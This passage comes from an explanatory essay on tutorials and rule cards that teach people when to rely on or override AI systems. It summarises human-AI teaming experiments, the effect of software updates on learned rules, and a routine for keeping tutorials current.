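2. Assume that the learner starts with some habit, such as letting the AI answer when in doubt, and that each teaching case changes this habit for all sufficiently similar questions.
3. Try each question as a teaching case, with narrower and wider ideas of what counts as similar. Work out how many mistakes the learner and the AI would then make over the whole collection.
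4. Keep the case that removes the most mistakes, and repeat until there are enough cases.

Suppose a learner answers every question alone. On 20 soccer questions, the learner gets 12 right and the AI gets all 20 right, so a soccer case that teaches "let the AI answer" would remove 8 mistakes. On 10 American football questions, the learner gets 6 right and the AI gets none, so if the learner applied the lesson there too, it would remove only 2 mistakes overall. A music case might remove 5. The algorithm would pick the soccer-only case first and the music case second. It would also show the learner questions near the edge of the soccer group, to discourage them from extending the lesson to American football.

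If learners behave as modeled, and every group contains only questions with the same best choice, the method achieves at least 1 − 1/*e*, or about 63%, of the improvement from the best possible set of cases. But this guarantee depends on information about the learners' habits and abilities. In one simulation, learners were 16.7 percentage points below ideal before teaching. Thirty cases reduced the gap to 6.4 points when the algorithm had this information. When it had none and learners learned imprecisely, the gap was still 15.1 points. The researchers had no such information about the people in their main experiment.

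In that experiment, 150 participants in three equal groups answered questions about passages of text. The simulated AI was always right on some topics and always wrong on others. One group worked through nine cases chosen by the algorithm. After each case, they saw the answer, two contrasting questions and some typical words from the topic, then wrote down a lesson. The second group studied cases chosen with LIME, a common explanation method that estimates how much each word contributed to an answer. They saw LIME's highlights and also wrote lessons, but got no contrasting questions. The third group received no teaching.

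In the test, people could answer a question themselves or press a button to let the AI answer. The untaught group, unlike the taught groups, could see the AI's answer before pressing the button. The scores, out of 100, measure how closely the words of each answer matched those of the correct answer.

| | Cases from the algorithm | Cases with LIME highlights | No teaching, AI's answer visible |
|---|---|---|---|
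| Overall score | 58.2 | 52.9 | 57.6 |
| Score on questions people answered themselves | 67.6 | 56.9 | 57.6 |
| Score on questions people left to the AI | 50.7 | 48.1 | 57.8 |
| Share of questions left to the AI | 55% | 45% | 49% |

The teaching made no overall difference compared with letting untaught people see the AI's answer. The untaught group had an advantage, which makes this result less discouraging. But the AI alone scored 46.7, so people who handed it questions at random would have scored about 47 on those questions. The taught group scored 50.7, only 4 points higher, which is within the margin of error of 4.7 points.

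The lessons people wrote down suggest one reason. In the group that saw the algorithm's cases, 25 of 50 people wrote the right lessons, such as that the AI was good at soccer, compared with 14 of 50 in the LIME group. This favours contrasting cases over highlights as teaching material, although the two tutorials used different questions. Those 25 people scored 62.8 overall, against 53.5 for the rest of their group, but they may have been more careful generally. Even they scored only 53.4 on questions they left to the AI. Because the AI was always right or always wrong on a given topic, they must often have ignored the lessons they had written.

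The gap mentioned earlier between practised and unpractised topics was not significant, so it is only weak evidence that lessons fail to transfer.

### Finding where people misjudge the AI

Half of the participants had failed to work out the right lesson for themselves, so the next step was to write it for them. *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (Mozannar, Lee and colleagues, 2023) presents IntegrAI, a system that looks for groups of cases where people rely on an AI too much or too little and describes each group in words. It leaves out AI errors that everybody already catches, which fits the advice to omit failures that users already expect.

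Their main test used blurred photographs taken from cars. People had to say whether a photograph contained a traffic light, with advice from an image-recognition program. To find the groups, the researchers first recorded what 25 people answered without the AI and when they used its advice. The software then converted each photograph into a list of numbers, so that similar scenes had similar numbers, and searched for a group of neighbouring photographs with a large gain:

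gain = mistakes under people's present habits − mistakes if they followed the new rule

For example, if people usually ignored the AI on 100 photographs of motorways at night and made 30 mistakes, while the AI made 12, the rule "use the AI" would have a gain of 18. The algorithm tries both "use the AI" and "ignore the AI" for each group. It favours groups that are neither tiny nor very large and in which the same choice is best for most photographs. After adding a rule, the algorithm assumes people will follow that rule and searches for the next group.

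A language model then writes the description, starting with captions for 15 photographs from the group and 5 from outside it. The software finds the outside photograph that fits the description best and the inside photograph that fits it worst, and gives both to the language model to revise the description. In one example, the first description was of motorways at night in any weather. It missed that the roads were empty, because captions don't mention the absence of cars. A photograph of a busy city street at night exposed the omission, and after two rounds the description included the lack of traffic.

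Each lesson is much like a rule card, but generated automatically. The learner judges a photograph, finds out whether they and the AI were right, and then sees the description of the photograph's group, the recommendation, the accuracy of people and the AI on that group, and more examples. Lessons the learner got wrong are repeated. The lessons don't explain why the AI does badly on the group. An explanation would help with photographs that the description doesn't quite fit.

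The researchers also tested the lessons on multiple-choice exam questions, where GPT-3.5, an older language model, gave the advice. Everyone who received AI advice also saw an explanation, which was either a box around the supposed traffic light with a confidence score or a sentence giving reasons for the exam answer. The experiments therefore compare explanations alone with explanations plus training.

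| | Traffic lights | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| Advice and explanation | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| Advice, explanation and training | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| Advice, explanation, training and on-screen recommendations | 79.9% | 73.7% |
| Advice, explanation and on-screen recommendations | 81.4% | 69.8% |

For traffic lights, training raised accuracy by 5.4 points, which was significant. Trained people were also faster, taking 5.9 seconds per photograph compared with 7.8. This is the best result for training in any of these trials, because the AI was real, the lessons covered when to use it, and the comparison group already had explanations. That group had also read a page of facts about the AI, including its average accuracy and its accuracy on some kinds of photograph.

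(Some of those facts were hard to use. The page put the AI's accuracy at 86% on photographs with no traffic lights and 62% on those with one to four, but anyone who knew which kind of photograph they were looking at had no need of the AI. A boundary condition is useful only if people can recognise it before they know the answer.)

Another group practised on photographs selected by a different algorithm and got feedback without the descriptions. They scored 80.4%, which was not significantly better than no training. The two kinds of training differed by 2.2 points, with a standard error of about 1.9, so practice alone may explain much of the gain, as it may in Linja's studies of rule cards. I therefore think Mozannar and colleagues go too far in taking this group's result as evidence that the gain came from the lessons and not just from familiarity with the task.

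Training did not affect performance on the exam questions. One likely reason is that people working alone scored 20 points below the AI, so learning that it was weak in a subject was little help if they knew even less about it. Mozannar and colleagues also point out that some of the model's explanations included statements of uncertainty, so people without training already had a warning.

Unlike the lessons, the on-screen recommendations told people what to do as each case came up. For traffic lights, adding them to training raised the share of photographs on which people pressed the button to use the AI's answer from 25.5% to 66.5%, and brought their accuracy close to the AI's own. Being told to ignore an AI apparently doesn't help much without some idea of why. On the exam questions, people who got recommendations without training scored about five points lower and took six seconds longer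 per question, though the drop in accuracy was not significant after correcting for multiple comparisons.

### Warnings during the work

Recommendations are one way to give people a lesson when they need it, and on-screen warnings are another. In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) used warnings showing how often the AI was right on a certain kind of case, which were more like a quick reference than a tutorial.

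The researchers recruited 225 people for three tasks: spotting fake hotel reviews, classifying satellite images and identifying birds. For each task, one group worked alone, one saw an AI's answers, and one saw the answers with warnings. No group saw computed explanations. The AI was a simulation that got 19 of 20 ordinary cases right, but only 2 of 5 in one set of difficult cases and 1 of 5 in another. The warnings appeared on those ten cases. The researchers told everyone with AI help that the AI was 90% accurate, although it got only 22 of the 30 cases right, or 73%.

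People with warnings did significantly better than people working alone on the reviews and the birds, but their overall performance was not significantly better on any of the three tasks than that of people who saw the AI's answers without warnings. With about 25 people per group, the experiment would have missed a moderate benefit.

The results for particular kinds of cases are more informative. One difficult group consisted of two similar woodpeckers. People could tell them apart alone, did significantly worse when they saw the AI's mostly wrong answers, and did well again when a warning accompanied those answers. Here, the description clearly reduced overreliance.

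In the fake-review task, the warnings didn't significantly improve accuracy on the difficult cases. Cabrera and colleagues suggest that people didn't know what to do once they knew the AI was probably wrong. But a review is either genuine or fake, so if the AI is right only 20% of the time on reviews with more than three exclamation marks, the opposite answer is right 80% of the time. Someone who followed the AI on the ordinary reviews and reversed its answer on the difficult ones would have scored 19 + 3 + 4 = 26 out of 30, or 87%. The AI alone scored 73%, and participants did worse than that. A rule card that told people to choose the opposite answer might have helped more than the percentage alone did.

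People may also have needed time to learn how to use the warnings. In an exploratory analysis of the reviews task, accuracy in the group with warnings rose by about 0.6 percentage points per case, or roughly 18 points over the session. A short practice session beforehand might have produced that improvement earlier.

### Teaching how the system works

A tutorial might also improve reliance by explaining how the system works. Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2012) tested such a tutorial in *Tell Me More?*, the music recommender study mentioned earlier. They gave 62 people a 15-minute introduction to the recommender's controls, then spent another 15 minutes teaching about half of them how it works internally, such as how it decides that two artists are similar. Everyone then used the recommender at home for several days.

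People given the longer tutorial understood the recommender better than the others, right after the tutorial and at the end of the study. The others' understanding didn't improve significantly with use, but their average confidence in it rose from 4.5 to 5.25 out of 7. By the end, they were about as confident as the longer-tutorial group. This is a good argument against relying on users to learn a system just by using it.

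The understanding was less clearly useful. The two groups' satisfaction with the music didn't differ significantly. People whose understanding improved most during the study were more likely to feel that adjusting the recommender had been worth the effort, but this accounted for only 7% of the variation in their answers, and the correlation doesn't show that the tutorial affected those answers. Kulesza and colleagues didn't include computed explanations, and a song recommendation isn't right or wrong in the way a fraud flag is, so the study can't show whether such lessons improve appropriate reliance.

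Some training covers machine learning in general instead of a single system. Chiang and Yin (2022), in *Exploring the Effects of Machine Learning Literacy Interventions on Laypeople's Reliance*, studied ways to improve people's knowledge of machine learning. *Knowing About Knowing* cites their work as evidence that this knowledge shapes trust and reliance. General knowledge could help someone who works with a dozen systems, but they wouldn't learn from it that one program misreads unclosed zeros. The *Knowing About Knowing* experiment used a tutorial to address people's misjudgement of their own abilities. According to the dataset that He, Kuiper and Gadiraju published in 2025, the tutorial aimed to counter the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with little skill overestimate how good they are. People's judgement of their own ability matters because deciding whether to follow advice depends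 on how good both the AI and the user are.

### Better discrimination or more suspicion

Most of these trials report accuracy without separating overreliance from underreliance, so the evidence for why people improved is only indirect. Training seems to have caused little of the general suspicion that tutorial B produced in the earlier example. It increased use of the AI's answer from 16.5% to 25.5% for the traffic lights, and people who learned from the algorithm's cases left more questions to the AI than untaught people did. In Cabrera's experiment, people who saw warnings on the difficult cases seemed to rely more on the AI's answers to the ordinary ones. Telling people where a system fails may reassure them about the other cases.

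A uniform increase in reliance on the AI can't explain the traffic light result either. Always accepting the AI's answer would have scored 79.0% and always ignoring it 78.5%, but trained people scored 82.6%. They must have become better at choosing between the AI's answer and their own, or at spotting traffic lights in blurred photographs. The lessons gave them practice at both. The woodpecker result is clearer evidence that they became better at choosing, because people rejected bad advice there without needing any new knowledge of birds, but each person saw only five of those cases.

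In Lai's tutorials, the gains came mainly from learning about fake reviews. The model's answer wasn't visible in the first and third experiments, so people had no explicit advice to accept or reject. A bank might be happy with training that makes its analysts better at recognising fraud, but that improvement would not show that they understood the detector.

Training on traffic lights added 5.4 points, more than the two to four points that explanations added in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, but the tasks and systems differed too much to say that training would have beaten explanations in either experiment.

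These results also come from systems whose strengths and weaknesses the researchers had measured on cases like those in the test. *To Err Is AI!* (2024), which studies debugging an AI as another way to improve reliance, notes that people often get advice on unfamiliar kinds of data. Lessons about known groups of cases would be less useful on such data, and users might trust those lessons too much.

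For a task like the traffic lights, where people are about as good as the AI and make different mistakes, the evidence favours providing both training and explanations. Where people know far less than the AI, as with the exam questions, there is no good evidence yet that a short course adds anything. The evidence for replacing explanations with training is weaker still. The only comparison between a tutorial alone and an explanation alone is a rough one from the fake reviews, where the explanation seems to have worked better.

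| Task | What people learned | Comparison with computed explanations | Outcome measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake reviews, first experiment | Patterns in fake reviews | None | Accuracy | About 60% after tutorials, higher than without; significant for two of the five |
| Fake reviews, second experiment | Same | Tutorial alone against tutorial plus highlights | Accuracy | About 60% against 70% |
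| Fake reviews, third experiment | Same | Highlights alone against tutorial plus highlights | Accuracy | Better with both, by perhaps five points |
| Questions about passages | Topics on which the AI is good or bad | Teaching with LIME highlights; no explanations in the test | Answer quality | 58.2 after the algorithm's cases, 52.9 after LIME and 57.6 untaught with the AI's answer visible |
| Traffic lights | When to use or ignore the AI | Explanation alone against explanation plus training | Accuracy | 77.2% against 82.6% |
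| Exam questions | When to use or ignore the AI | Explanation alone against explanation plus training | Accuracy | 75.0% against 74.4%; no significant difference |
| Reviews, satellite images and birds | How often the AI is right on difficult cases, from warnings during the task | None | Accuracy and trust | Better than working alone on two tasks; no significant overall gain over advice without warnings; no change in trust |
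| Music recommendations | How the recommender works | None | Understanding and satisfaction | Better understanding; no significant difference in satisfaction |

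## Keeping a tutorial accurate as systems change

A software update can make a tutorial inaccurate. If the update fixes a failure that the tutorial describes, people who learned about that failure will keep doubting output that is now good. If the update introduces a new failure, they won't know to look for it.

### A Tesla rule several versions later

Linja's rule about FSD driving down the middle of unmarked residential roads dates from late 2021. Later reports suggest the behavior has become less common but hasn't disappeared.

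In August 2022, Tesla changed how the software works out where the lanes are. According to Tesla North's *Tesla FSD Beta v10.69 Release Notes* (2022), the new version combined camera images with coarse map data, such as the number of lanes, and made 44% fewer errors on "lane topology". A driver can't tell from that figure whether the car now keeps to its own side of an unmarked street. The reason on the rule card was Linja's guess that the car treats the kerbs as the edges of its lane. If the software now gets the number of lanes from a map, that guess may be wrong even on streets where the car still drives down the middle. Drivers might then need to watch for roads with bad map data as well as missing lane markings.

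Torque News' *Tesla FSD and Rendering Lane Markings* describes a later version that was better at keeping away from the centre of unmarked roads and drew its own yellow line on the display. But a driver quoted in Torque News' *Tesla Cybertruck Owner Says Twice Last Week FSD Has Taken Me Straight* felt the car drifting towards the centre when heavy snow hid the markings. In August 2026, an owner reviewing version 14 in CleanTechnica's *What Tesla Full Self Driving V14 Still Can't Do* praised it for keeping precisely to the middle of the lane. That is encouraging, but keeping to the middle of a lane is a different skill from working out where an unmarked lane is.

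None of these reports gives a failure rate, so they don't justify either keeping the rule as it is or deleting it. A better card would give the date of the original reports, say that later versions seem to do this less, and tell drivers to watch for it where snow or new asphalt hides the lines. The *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* page of Tesla's owner's manual has a broader warning that the feature may not operate exactly as described, depending on the software version.

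A driver who still believes the 2021 rule will be slightly too ready to take over, which does little harm. Outdated beliefs about where a system is reliable are more dangerous.

### Better AI, worse decisions

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, give the example of a doctor who has learned to trust an AI's predictions about elderly patients. The developer then replaces the AI, which is 95% accurate, with one that is 98% accurate but makes its mistakes on elderly patients. The doctor may now make worse decisions about those patients.

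To test this, the researchers had people recruited online play a game in which they inspected 150 objects for defects with a simulated AI called Marvin. For each object, players could either accept Marvin's answer, which earned 4 cents if it was right and lost 16 cents if it was wrong, or have the correct answer computed, which earned nothing. At first, Marvin was right 80% of the time and made mistakes in a pattern that players could learn, such as failing on blue squares. Halfway through, its accuracy rose to 85%. For some players, it now failed on only some of the objects it used to get wrong, such as small blue squares. For others, it failed on objects it used to get right.

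The cost of an outdated rule can be calculated from the payments. The table uses a hypothetical case in which 20 of every 100 objects are blue squares and, after the incompatible update, all 15 of Marvin's errors involve other objects.

| Earnings per 100 objects | Before the update | After a compatible update | After an incompatible update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player accepts everything except blue squares | $3.20 | $3.20 | $0.20 |
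| Player accepts everything | $0 | $1.00 | $1.00 |
| Player knows Marvin's current errors | $3.20 | $3.40 | $3.40 |

After the incompatible update, the player who still uses the old rule accepts 65 right answers and 15 wrong ones, earning $2.60 and losing $2.40. Someone who had never learned a rule and accepted everything would do better, so an outdated tutorial can be worse than no tutorial.

After the incompatible update, the real players performed worse than they would have with the old, less accurate Marvin, because they had to learn a new pattern of errors. Their performance improved after compatible updates. The players saw the result of every decision, so they could at least notice that something had changed, while a loan officer might wait years to find out.

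The researchers also checked how often ordinary retraining causes this problem. They defined

compatibility = cases that both versions get right / cases that the old version got right

and compared models trained on 200 examples with replacements trained on 5,000. On credit risk, compatibility was 66% for one type of model and 63% for another, so about a third of the cases that the old model got right became errors. For one model that predicted deaths in hospital, it was only 40%. Few real updates would start from a model trained on 200 examples, so these figures probably exaggerate the usual disruption.

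Developers can make an updated model more compatible with the old one by penalizing it during training for each new error on a case the old model got right. Bansal and colleagues found that a small penalty improved compatibility with little loss of accuracy, while a large one could reduce accuracy a lot. Martinez, Gal and colleagues tailored the penalty to individual users in *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020). This improved the trade-off between compatibility and accuracy by around 20% on average and by up to 300% for certain users.

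Even a perfectly compatible update can make a rule card wrong, because the compatibility measure doesn't count errors that the developer has fixed. In the game, an outdated card costs a player who avoids all blue squares only 20 cents per 100 objects. The loss could be much larger where checking is slow or where people have stopped using the system.

### Language models and old reputations

Language models make it harder to keep a tutorial accurate. A digit classifier has ten possible answers, and someone can tabulate its mistakes in an afternoon. People ask a general-purpose language model to do almost anything, so nobody can list all the tasks, let alone all the ways it fails at them.

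Saßmannshausen and Wagener (2026), in *Rethink Your Mental Model in the Age of Generative AI*, point out that users can't see what generative AI models can and can't do, and that this keeps changing. For example, a model may write a good poem in Spanish but fail when asked for one of exactly 25 words. They also note that models like GPT-4o and o1-preview solved less than 2% of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. Those models date from 2024, and current ones solve research problems in mathematics. A tutorial that still used the old figure would discourage people from using models for mathematics, which they now do extremely well.

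Some of Linja's 2023 sample rules for ChatGPT have held up better than others. One is that the system has no access to anything after a certain date, which is no longer true of assistants that search the web. Another is to break a complicated question into parts, which is less necessary now but does no harm.

People also keep outdated impressions that didn't come from a tutorial. Hoefer cites research by Moran in which people who had learned the limits of early assistants such as Siri and Alexa didn't test those limits again after the assistants improved. Hoefer saw something similar with TellTime, a calendar that turns spoken accounts of a day into entries. It could usually handle long stories told out of order, but some of the 18 participants spoke in clipped phrases like "9 am ate breakfast". Two of them attributed this caution to Siri and to Zoom's transcription feature. The computer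 science students were the most cautious, while people with less experience of technology were more willing to experiment.

Hoefer suggests showing users examples that contradict their earlier experience and giving them a safe place to alter those examples and see what happens. For TellTime, one example could be a rambling story that the calendar gets right. Most lessons in a cognitive tutorial correct people who expect too much of the system, but after an update, some lessons will need to show people that it can do more than they expect.

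### Whether language models have failures worth teaching

The training on exam questions described earlier made no difference to accuracy, and one possible reason is that the language model's errors followed no pattern. In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, Stringham and colleagues checked this by sorting questions into existing categories, such as school subjects, and calculating two figures for each:

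coverage = errors in the category / all the model's errors

error ratio = errors in the category / correct answers in the category

A category with high coverage accounts for many of the model's mistakes, and one with a high error ratio is a place where mistakes are common. The researchers counted a category as worth teaching if its error ratio was at least 0.5, meaning that the model was wrong at least one time in three. (By the earlier estimate for ordinary use, the digit program misreads about 30% of unclosed zeros. That is a ratio of 0.43, so the zero rule would narrowly miss the cutoff.)

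| Model and questions | Categories worth teaching | Share of the model's errors |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, mathematics exams | 5 | 100% |
| GPT-3.5, health exams | 2 | 36.7% |
| GPT-3.5, school mathematics | 5 | 37.6% |
| GPT-4o, school mathematics | 1 | 11.2% |

So teachable patterns exist, but the results are only partly encouraging. Every category of mathematics exam qualified for GPT-3.5, so the lesson would simply be not to use it for those exams. For GPT-4o, the stronger model, only one pattern qualified, and someone who learned it would still be unprepared for almost 89% of the model's errors on school mathematics. If better models generally have fewer and smaller failure patterns, tutorials will become less useful as models improve. But two models tested on one set of problems can't establish a trend, and a lower cutoff might make sense for a model that rarely fails. The researchers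 also excluded one type of school problem as an outlier because accuracy on it was 0%, although such a consistent failure would be the easiest to teach.

They next tested whether software could rediscover these patterns from the individual errors. Another model scored each of the software's descriptions from 1 to 5 for how well it matched a known pattern. The simplest method, which gave GPT-4o all the wrong answers and asked what they had in common, averaged between 2.9 and 4.5 depending on the model and questions. IntegrAI, the system behind the earlier training, never averaged above 3.25. The researchers considered a 4 detailed enough to teach from, but found that descriptions scoring 3 often left out something important and could mislead people. The scoring also did not penalize invented patterns, so a person would still have to check each description against new cases before putting it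 on a card.

Finally, Stringham and colleagues tested whether teaching helped people predict the model's failures. Twenty people looked at exam questions and said whether they would use the AI for each. They then learned IntegrAI's descriptions of the model's strengths and weaknesses and went through the same questions again. Eighteen of the 20 became better at predicting where the model would fail, and the average improvement was large (0.88 standard deviations). The earlier experiment had judged the same descriptions by people's final answers, which may not improve if people who expect an error have no better answer.

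The participants in the new study, however, were doctoral students in language processing and their friends. The researchers had given up on recruiting online after many people in a pilot misunderstood the task or didn't take it seriously. More attentive learners may account for part of the difference. The study also had no untaught group, so we don't know how much people would have improved just from seeing the questions twice.

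People's accuracy at predicting failures rose from 13% to 87% on questions about global facts but fell from 64% to 12% on moral scenarios and from 50% to 8% on machine learning. In the subjects where they got worse, people seem to have applied descriptions to questions that didn't fit them. A tutorial about a language model probably needs to give people as much practice at recognising when a rule doesn't apply as at recalling the rule.

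### Learning a translator's mistakes by using it

People who use a translation program may be unable to tell whether a given translation is correct. *Measuring Users' Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration* (Han, Balepur and colleagues, 2026) studied whether such users learn where a program fails. Its 45 participants, recruited online, received 16 passages of spoken French with English translations by Whisper, a widely used speech program. They could send any sentence to a simulated professional translator. A separate AI then used the finished passage to answer a multiple-choice question, so participants couldn't succeed through their own general knowledge.

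A correct answer earned up to 12 points, minus a share for each sentence sent away, so sending one sentence from a four-sentence passage reduced the reward to 9. A wrong answer lost 6 points. The best strategy was therefore to send only the sentence whose mistranslation would change the answer.

Accuracy rose by about 1.5 percentage points per question, or roughly 22 percentage points over the session. But people with basic French earned no more points per question at the end than at the start, apparently because they sent away more sentences instead of choosing better ones. Those with intermediate French improved fastest.

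Some participants also saw a computed explanation, either the program's transcript of the spoken French or highlights on probable errors in the English.

| | Average final score | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Translation only | 46.9 | 64.6% |
| With transcript | 49.8 | 68.0% |
| With highlighted errors | 38.5 | 70.0% |

The highlights produced the most correct answers but the lowest score, because people tended to send away anything highlighted. The transcript helped mainly people with intermediate French, who averaged 56.7 with it and 30.0 without it. Fluent speakers scored lower with the transcript (54.2 versus 71.0), perhaps because they read it instead of listening. Each of these subgroups had only five or six people, so the result for fluent speakers in particular could easily be due to chance.

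Participants learned most readily from awkward or incomplete English and from unclear audio. The program did worse on sport than on science, but participants were worst at using the topic, even though they knew every passage would be about one or the other. A rule card could state this pattern in a sentence. Han and colleagues didn't test one, but the pattern looks well suited to a tutorial because users seem unlikely to discover it alone. Awkward English may stop being a useful warning as translation programs become more fluent, and people who had learned to depend on it would then miss the errors that remain.

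### Consultants who learned to use GPT-4

Training in how to use a language model can make people rely on it too much. In 2023, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave some management consultants GPT-4 and had others work without it. According to Saßmannshausen and Wagener's summary, GPT-4 made consultants faster and better on tasks within its abilities, but consultants without it did better on a task beyond GPT-4's abilities.

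A third group got GPT-4 along with videos and documents on how to use it effectively. On the task chosen to be beyond GPT-4's ability, consultants had to advise a company on which of its brands to invest in, and the figures were misleading without details from interview notes. About 84% of those without AI gave the right advice, compared with 70% of those with GPT-4 and 60% of those with GPT-4 and the training.

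The training taught people how to get good results from the model but didn't teach them to spot a task like this one, so it wasn't a cognitive tutorial. It may have made them more confident in whatever the model produced. A company could easily offer its staff similar training today and believe it had dealt with overreliance. The result comes from a single task that a current model might well solve, which is another reason to test any lesson on the model people actually use.

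### A maintenance routine

Linja considers tutorials easy to update because the author can revise the original analysis and replace the obsolete rules. This is true for the digit program, which anyone with the labelled images can rerun in minutes. A Tesla rule is harder to update because someone has to drive the car or read a new batch of owners' posts and discard those about older versions.

For a system that the author can rerun, such as the bank's fraud detector, the routine could have five steps:

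1. Date each rule. Record the software version, where the evidence came from, and the test cases behind it, including similar cases that the system got right.
2. Rerun those cases at every release. Add some fresh ones, in case the developer has fixed only the known examples, and a random sample of ordinary cases. A language model can answer the same question differently each time, so run each case several times.
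3. Compare the old and new results case by case, because a rise in overall accuracy can hide new errors.
4. Withdraw or reword rules that no longer hold, and look for patterns in the new errors.
5. Tell users what changed, preferably before they start using the new version.

The comparison in step 3 has four possible results:

| Old version | New version | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Keep the rule and update its date |
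| Wrong | Right | Check more cases, then reword or withdraw the rule |
| Right | Wrong | Look for a pattern, and warn users even before finding the cause |
| Right | Right | Nothing |

Suppose a new version of the detector takes distance into account. The old version flagged all 20 test cases of innocent customers crossing the bridge at Sault Ste. Marie, and the new one flags none. The true false-alarm rate for such cases could still be as high as 14%, so it would be sensible to tell analysts that these false alarms have become much rarer and to test more cases before withdrawing the rule.

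Deleting an outdated rule card won't make analysts forget the rule. Linja proposes a "change management" rule card that shows the old behaviour next to the new. Marvin's players needed time to adjust despite having plenty of experience, so even experienced users should probably get a few practice cases, especially ones where the old rule now gives the wrong answer.

The routine also depends on knowing when a release has happened. Hoefer notes that a developer can replace the language model inside an assistant without changing the interface. A company that can't get advance notice of such changes could run a small, fixed set of test cases every week and investigate if the results shift.

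### Who has the failure data

Unlike most tutorial authors, the bank knows how its old fraud cases turned out, so it can test the detector without the vendor's help. A driver has no similar set of known outcomes, and neither does someone who uses a language model for many different tasks.

Developers usually hold far more data, as Tesla's records of phantom braking showed, but it may lack the details a lesson needs. Tesla breaks down its published safety figures by type of road and by whether FSD or a person was driving. It says it can't currently separate its fleet-wide data by every condition that might affect the risk, including traffic, weather and time of day. An author writing a rule about snow would need data separated by weather.

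Article 13 of the European Union's AI Act requires the provider of a "high-risk" system to give the organisations that use it clear and correct instructions. These must cover the system's accuracy, known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect that accuracy, and circumstances that could endanger health, safety or fundamental rights. They must also describe any changes that the provider had already planned when the system was first assessed. The original text scheduled these duties for August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, so a company needs to check whether they apply to its system yet.

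The bank's credit model would be on the law's high-risk list, but its fraud model would not, because the list makes an exception for detecting financial fraud. Article 13 doesn't apply directly to driving software either, because cars come under separate rules on vehicle approval. Article 53 requires providers of general-purpose models to explain the models' capabilities and limitations to companies that build products on them, but not to the people who use those products.

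Even where Article 13 applies, a provider could comply by stating in general terms that accuracy falls in certain circumstances. A rule card needs example cases and a failure rate, and the Act doesn't require providers to supply either. A bank that wants them would do better to ask before signing the contract, when it can also require notice of each release and a list of the test cases whose results have changed.
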